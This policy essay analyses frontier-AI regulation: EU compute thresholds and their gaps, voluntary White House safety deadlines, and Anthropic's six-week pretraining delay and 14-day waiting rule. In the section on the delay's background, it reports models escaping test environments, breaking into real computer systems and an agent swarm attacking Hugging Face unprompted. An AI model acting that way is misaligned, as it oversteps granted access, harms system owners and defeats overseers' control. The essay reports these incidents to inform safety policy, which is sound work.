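The remedy is for the Commission to treat a company as knowing that it will cross the threshold once managers approve the compute budget. This could give the Commission weeks or months of notice whatever chips the company uses, and the words of Article 52 seem to allow it. Erben and colleagues preferred a later notice because compute estimates are less certain at the planning stage. That uncertainty hardly affects whether a frontier run crosses the threshold, since a run planned at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still be well above 10²⁵ if the estimate were ten times too high.

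### How many models will pass

A threshold that covers a handful of models at first can soon cover hundreds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed several levels of training compute. Its median scenario assumed that the compute of the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year.

| Projection | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
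|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

Models reach a threshold of 10²⁷ only about a year later than 10²⁶, and the median projection still has more than 100 models above 10²⁷ by 2030. The projections count all models built on one pretraining run as a single model, much as the EU does. They also leave out models that are not notable, so the true totals could be much higher for thresholds far below the frontier.

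The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a quick way to exempt models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. If it had risen 4.6-fold a year since the Act entered into force in August 2024, it would now be around 3.5 × 10²⁶.

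Raising it that fast would keep the AI Office's workload manageable, but it assumes that only models near the frontier are dangerous. The Act gives this assumption some support by defining systemic risk relative to the most advanced models. Yet a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when another developer trains a stronger one. Better algorithms also make the same amount of compute more productive, by 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. At those rates, 10²⁵ FLOP today could achieve as much as between 4 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP did in August 2024. A regulator concerned with how dangerous a model is in absolute terms would therefore have a reason to lower the threshold.

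Governments could keep a low threshold for a short notification and use a higher one, or a capability test, for expensive duties. A small office that can read several hundred two-page notices a year can't evaluate that many models.

### The case for and against compute thresholds

Compute thresholds have two practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute before training a model, whereas capabilities can be tested only once the model is at least partly trained. Everyone can also use the same formula, which leaves less room for argument than Anthropic's current phrase, "significantly more capable".

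Outsiders can't easily check the result, because they don't know a cluster's utilisation. This is less of a problem in the EU than elsewhere, because the Commission can now demand a company's records and fine it for hiding a large run.

A more serious problem is that some powerful models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3 with relatively little extra training, and in January 2025 R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1. The Commission could designate a model like R1 under its separate power, but usually only after seeing what the model can do, so it would lose the advance notice that the threshold is meant to give.

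Post-training makes this problem worse because it can reduce the total compute a model needs. EU and Californian rules count post-training toward that total, so a company can't avoid them just by moving compute to a later stage. But Epoch AI roughly estimates that reinforcement learning let OpenAI reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. A model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the old methods might then need little more than 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

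Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, leaves another gap. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with one trillion active parameters generates one trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training the student takes another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the student's total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold even if training the teacher took 10²⁷ FLOP.

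Regulators could argue that examining the teacher model is enough when the same company trains both models, because a student seldom surpasses its teacher. But a different company might train the student on the teacher's public answers and leave out its safeguards. To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

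Compute thresholds are therefore useful for getting early notice of large training runs, but falling below one is weak evidence that a model is safe. The rules are most reasonable when crossing the threshold only starts an inquiry and other evidence can also start one. The EU comes closest to this because developers can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and regulators can designate models below it. Designation will depend, however, on how quickly a small office notices a dangerous model.

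### Checkpoints set by date

The Trump administration has mostly used voluntary agreements. An executive order in June 2026 set up a process for reviewing frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). Under this process, companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so outside auditors could not use it to plan even if they knew a company's exact compute.

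On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

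| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

These dates are the same for every company, whatever its chips, algorithms or release plans. An auditing firm can hire staff for January without guessing when Rubin clusters will be ready, and a developer can't postpone the deadline by using a more efficient training method. According to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to prevent models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". A company can build such controls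 before it knows which model will need them.

But a fixed date has no connection to risk. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, release a much stronger model on 2 January and meet both deadlines before the auditor had tested anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies face no legal penalty for missing the deadlines that do exist. The published deadlines also occur only once. Audits on a regular schedule, like California's quarterly summaries, would be easier to plan for, but they would still need a second trigger for models released between audits.

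## Anthropic's delayed training run of November 2026

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next generation of models in November 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the run by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The delay, which no law required, is the clearest case so far of a developer setting aside time for safety before a large training run.

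### From the July letter to Amodei's essays

Some of the pressure to slow down came from AI companies' own employees. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

That summer several companies had to slow parts of their work. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped from internal test environments, and some broke into real computer systems while pursuing their tasks, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a developer holding back a model specifically over cybersecurity.

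Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it too had paused training in some environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had security criteria to meet. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools were designed to alert safety staff within 30 minutes and to pause the activity automatically if they couldn't resolve the alert in that time.

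Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He had thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes two developments that changed his mind. AI had begun helping to build its successors across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

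He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while the United States kept its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). None of them has announced a matching delay to pretraining.

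### What Anthropic held back

Amodei said Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve alignment and the security of the new model's weights (its parameters). In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the next generation required a higher standard of both than the company had at the time. He also wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

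Security is a good reason to delay pretraining rather than only the release. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, including checkpoints saved during training, so a company that waits until just before release to improve its security may be months too late.

Some news reports confused the delayed run with other steps Anthropic took. Johnson, for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

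| Step | What Anthropic held back | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of the next generation | Satisfactory safety and security progress by January |
| Pause in general releases | Wide access to new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
| Limited internal deployment | Full staff use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
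| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the pause, which does not affect models already on sale. Amodei wrote that the pause had pushed back some launches, and that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough for more capable models.

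More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they come from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include several of the most senior people in capabilities research, and that dozens of others had moved in recent months. Anthropic may be giving up more here than in any other part of the plan, because those researchers would otherwise be improving the next model whether or not its pretraining had begun.

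Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this as a benefit of the delay. But the run was due in November and Amodei gave the figure on 30 November, so if all the fixes came after 1 November, they averaged about 600 a day. Many of the fixes were probably minor, automated or made before the delay. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws could have given someone access to the model weights.

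If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will delay the run again. The end of the delay therefore depends on results, which is better for safety than a fixed date, but Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied. An outside auditor could plan to finish some work by early January but could not count on having longer.

### The 14-day wait and the proposed law

Anthropic's researchers must now wait 14 days after they finish training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the waiting period might grow.

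The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. AI companies have long used models for routine work such as writing code to filter training data. In the most extreme case, a model could build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor could do the same. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

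In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it. Companies would also have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes these proposals at length and supports the risk assessments.

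Such a law would require an assessment before a cluster starts work on a new model, however much compute the run uses. It would therefore cover a developer that reached the frontier with an unusually efficient run, which might fall below a compute threshold. But the law would need a workable definition of a "new frontier model", particularly for companies that keep updating one base model.

Amodei also called for mandatory outside testing and for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic already has from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. The government would be able to block releases, internal use or training if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second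 Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A 60-day wait is longer than most of the gaps between OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. If each model had counted as a significant advance and the wait had started at its release, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex would each have had a successor before OpenAI could use them for research. Only GPT-5, which had no successor for 97 days, would have become available for research while it was still the newest model. With a 14-day wait, OpenAI could have used each model for at least two weeks before the next one came out. The law's effect would therefore depend heavily on which updates counted as significant.

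### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

The case for a waiting period is stronger if new models speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

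METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index to compare how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
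| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI help caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to more complex work.

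METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But training compute excludes most of the chips that researchers use for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

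Tadepalli's argument uses a simple model:

research progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would raise it by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. So in this example AI help alone provides 46% of the gain, and the rest needs more chips. The exponents are assumptions, and other values would change these shares.

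The public can't check much of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Constantin, Anthropic has since said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research.

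### What the chips did during the delay

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know which cluster the company had reserved for the run or how it has used the chips since November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) stresses that the delay applies to pretraining, not all research and development, so Anthropic could have used the chips for experiments, post-training or serving customers.

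Anthropic had good reasons to keep its hardware in use. A completely idle gigawatt site would lose about $1.1 billion in depreciation over six weeks, and Anthropic had already rented Colossus 1 to serve its subscribers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its computing power for their post-training, in which case the "pause" would be an ordinary gap between runs.

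The delay could also have coincided with a hardware change. Rubin began shipping in volume between August and October 2026. If operators need up to three months to make a new generation reliable in a familiar rack, the first Rubin clusters suitable for long training runs would be ready between November and January. Nvidia reported in November that Anthropic had gained access to more Blackwell and Rubin capacity. A company expecting Rubin in January could have announced a delay and given up very little by waiting.

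However, Anthropic may not have needed Rubin. By then it had used Project Rainier's Trainium2 chips for a year and had access to Google's TPUs. Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025. Rainier opened about ten months after Trainium2 became available. With the same lag, a large Trainium3 cluster would have opened around October 2026, before the original start date. No public record connects the January date to the opening of a particular site, so the hardware explanation remains a guess.

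The staff moves are some evidence that Anthropic's account of the delay is honest. A company waiting for a cluster might lend its pretraining team to other projects, but it would have less reason to move its reinforcement learning and inference staff. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so it could face legal trouble if its account were false. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them inspect the cluster's schedule and publish their findings.

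### The hardware overhang objection

Critics of pauses worry about hardware overhang. If a company keeps adding chips while it waits, capability can rise in one big jump instead of several modest steps, leaving less chance to discover problems along the way.

The size of the problem depends on the length of the pause. Suppose a company had planned a four-month run, its computing power doubles every seven months, and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Anthropic's own rate of growth in computing power is unknown, so the doubling time is Epoch AI's figure for the largest single site.

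| | Six-week delay | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power at the new start | 1.15 times | 3.3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, if research continues | 1.13 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute of a four-month run | 1.3 times | 9.8 times |
| How much later the company could finish the original run | 2 weeks | 8.5 months |

After a six-week delay, Anthropic could train with about 30% more effective compute than it had planned, much less than the twofold increase that once triggered new tests under OpenAI's rules. After a year's delay, the increase would be almost tenfold, about as large as the step OpenAI planned from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. This would be in addition to any increase already planned for the original run, and would exceed the sixfold safety buffers that Anthropic and Google once used.

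The last row shows why a short delay may postpone the end of training by so little. With more chips and better methods, the company could do the originally planned amount of training in about 92 days instead of 120, recovering four of the six weeks it had given up. This assumes that the new chips join the same cluster smoothly, which is optimistic given how long new racks take to become reliable.

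The year-long figures are less certain because a long pause would probably change how many chips companies bought. Investors might not pay for new data centres if developers could not train new models in them. If computing power doubled every 14 months during the pause, it would grow only 1.8-fold in the year. Effective compute would then grow 5.4-fold if research continued. A rule that also limited research would reduce the jump further.

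If only one developer pauses, it can also rent out its spare capacity, or its suppliers can sell the next chips to someone else. That computing power may then strengthen a rival instead of sitting idle until the pause ends. An industry-wide rule would prevent some of this, but it would leave more of the world's chips available for a sudden restart.

Engineers can't always use a much larger cluster straight away, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5. But if gw is right about OpenAI's rapid pretraining gains in 2026, an overhang can have a large effect once a company learns to use its chips.

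The most convincing reply is that the pause gains time even with an overhang. In the example, the company reaches the original level eight and a half months later than it would have without the pause. During that time, researchers could secure the weights and finish slow laboratory studies. When training resumed, a government could also prevent the tenfold jump by limiting how much each new run exceeded the last. The objection therefore strongly supports planning the end of a long pause, but it is a weak argument against a six-week delay.

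### Whether the waits are long enough

The six-week delay matters more for competition between companies than for forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. Modelling by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI, suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay and the company can catch up on much of the training later.

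Repeated waits would delay progress more than a single one, because each new generation of models would start helping with research later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimates the effect on earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
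|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

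Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and they are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. On these estimates, Amodei's proposal would gain months, much less than the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

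Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Even a 14-day delay for each of six more generations would total only 84 days.

Lifland is more favourable and thinks the experiment will give companies useful practice, but wants a much longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. Lifland doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, and the American lead over China could not safely provide even that much time. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei rejects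 a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small.

They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would prefer to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Tadepalli's analysis supports a cap, because research compute appears to be an important cause of Anthropic's acceleration. A cap would also depend less on judging whether a model is safe. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving users, which outsiders can't do by looking at a data centre.

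### Regulatory capture and the advantage to rivals

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means a company or industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic already has large safety teams and embedded evaluators, so it could meet the proposed requirements more easily than a new competitor. A rule that slowed everyone could also protect a company already ahead. Fudan University published a similar criticism before the delay, arguing that Anthropic had built a safety narrative that strengthened its market position.

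The critics are right that there is a conflict of interest, but parts of the plan don't fit their criticism well. Anthropic has accepted delays before any law required them of its competitors, and Amodei opposes using a federal law to cancel stricter state rules or weaken companies' liability. A rule may still be necessary even if Anthropic would benefit from it. The best protection against regulatory capture would be to apply the expensive duties only to frontier developers and let an independent agency set the waiting periods.

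Others worry that rivals will use the six weeks to catch up. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, losing six weeks would halve it. The loss could be smaller because Anthropic is still doing research and OpenAI also paused some training this year. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons.

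Amodei answers that a leading company can influence the others by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz accepts that this can spread good practices but objects that Anthropic also encourages a race to superintelligence by competing for the lead. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field.

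Rivals have so far matched some of Anthropic's promises. The White House Accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. Yet according to Constantin, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement on 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the delay. If competitors adopt neither a waiting period nor a delay before training, Anthropic will have a strong commercial reason to start its run in January even if some safety work is unfinished.
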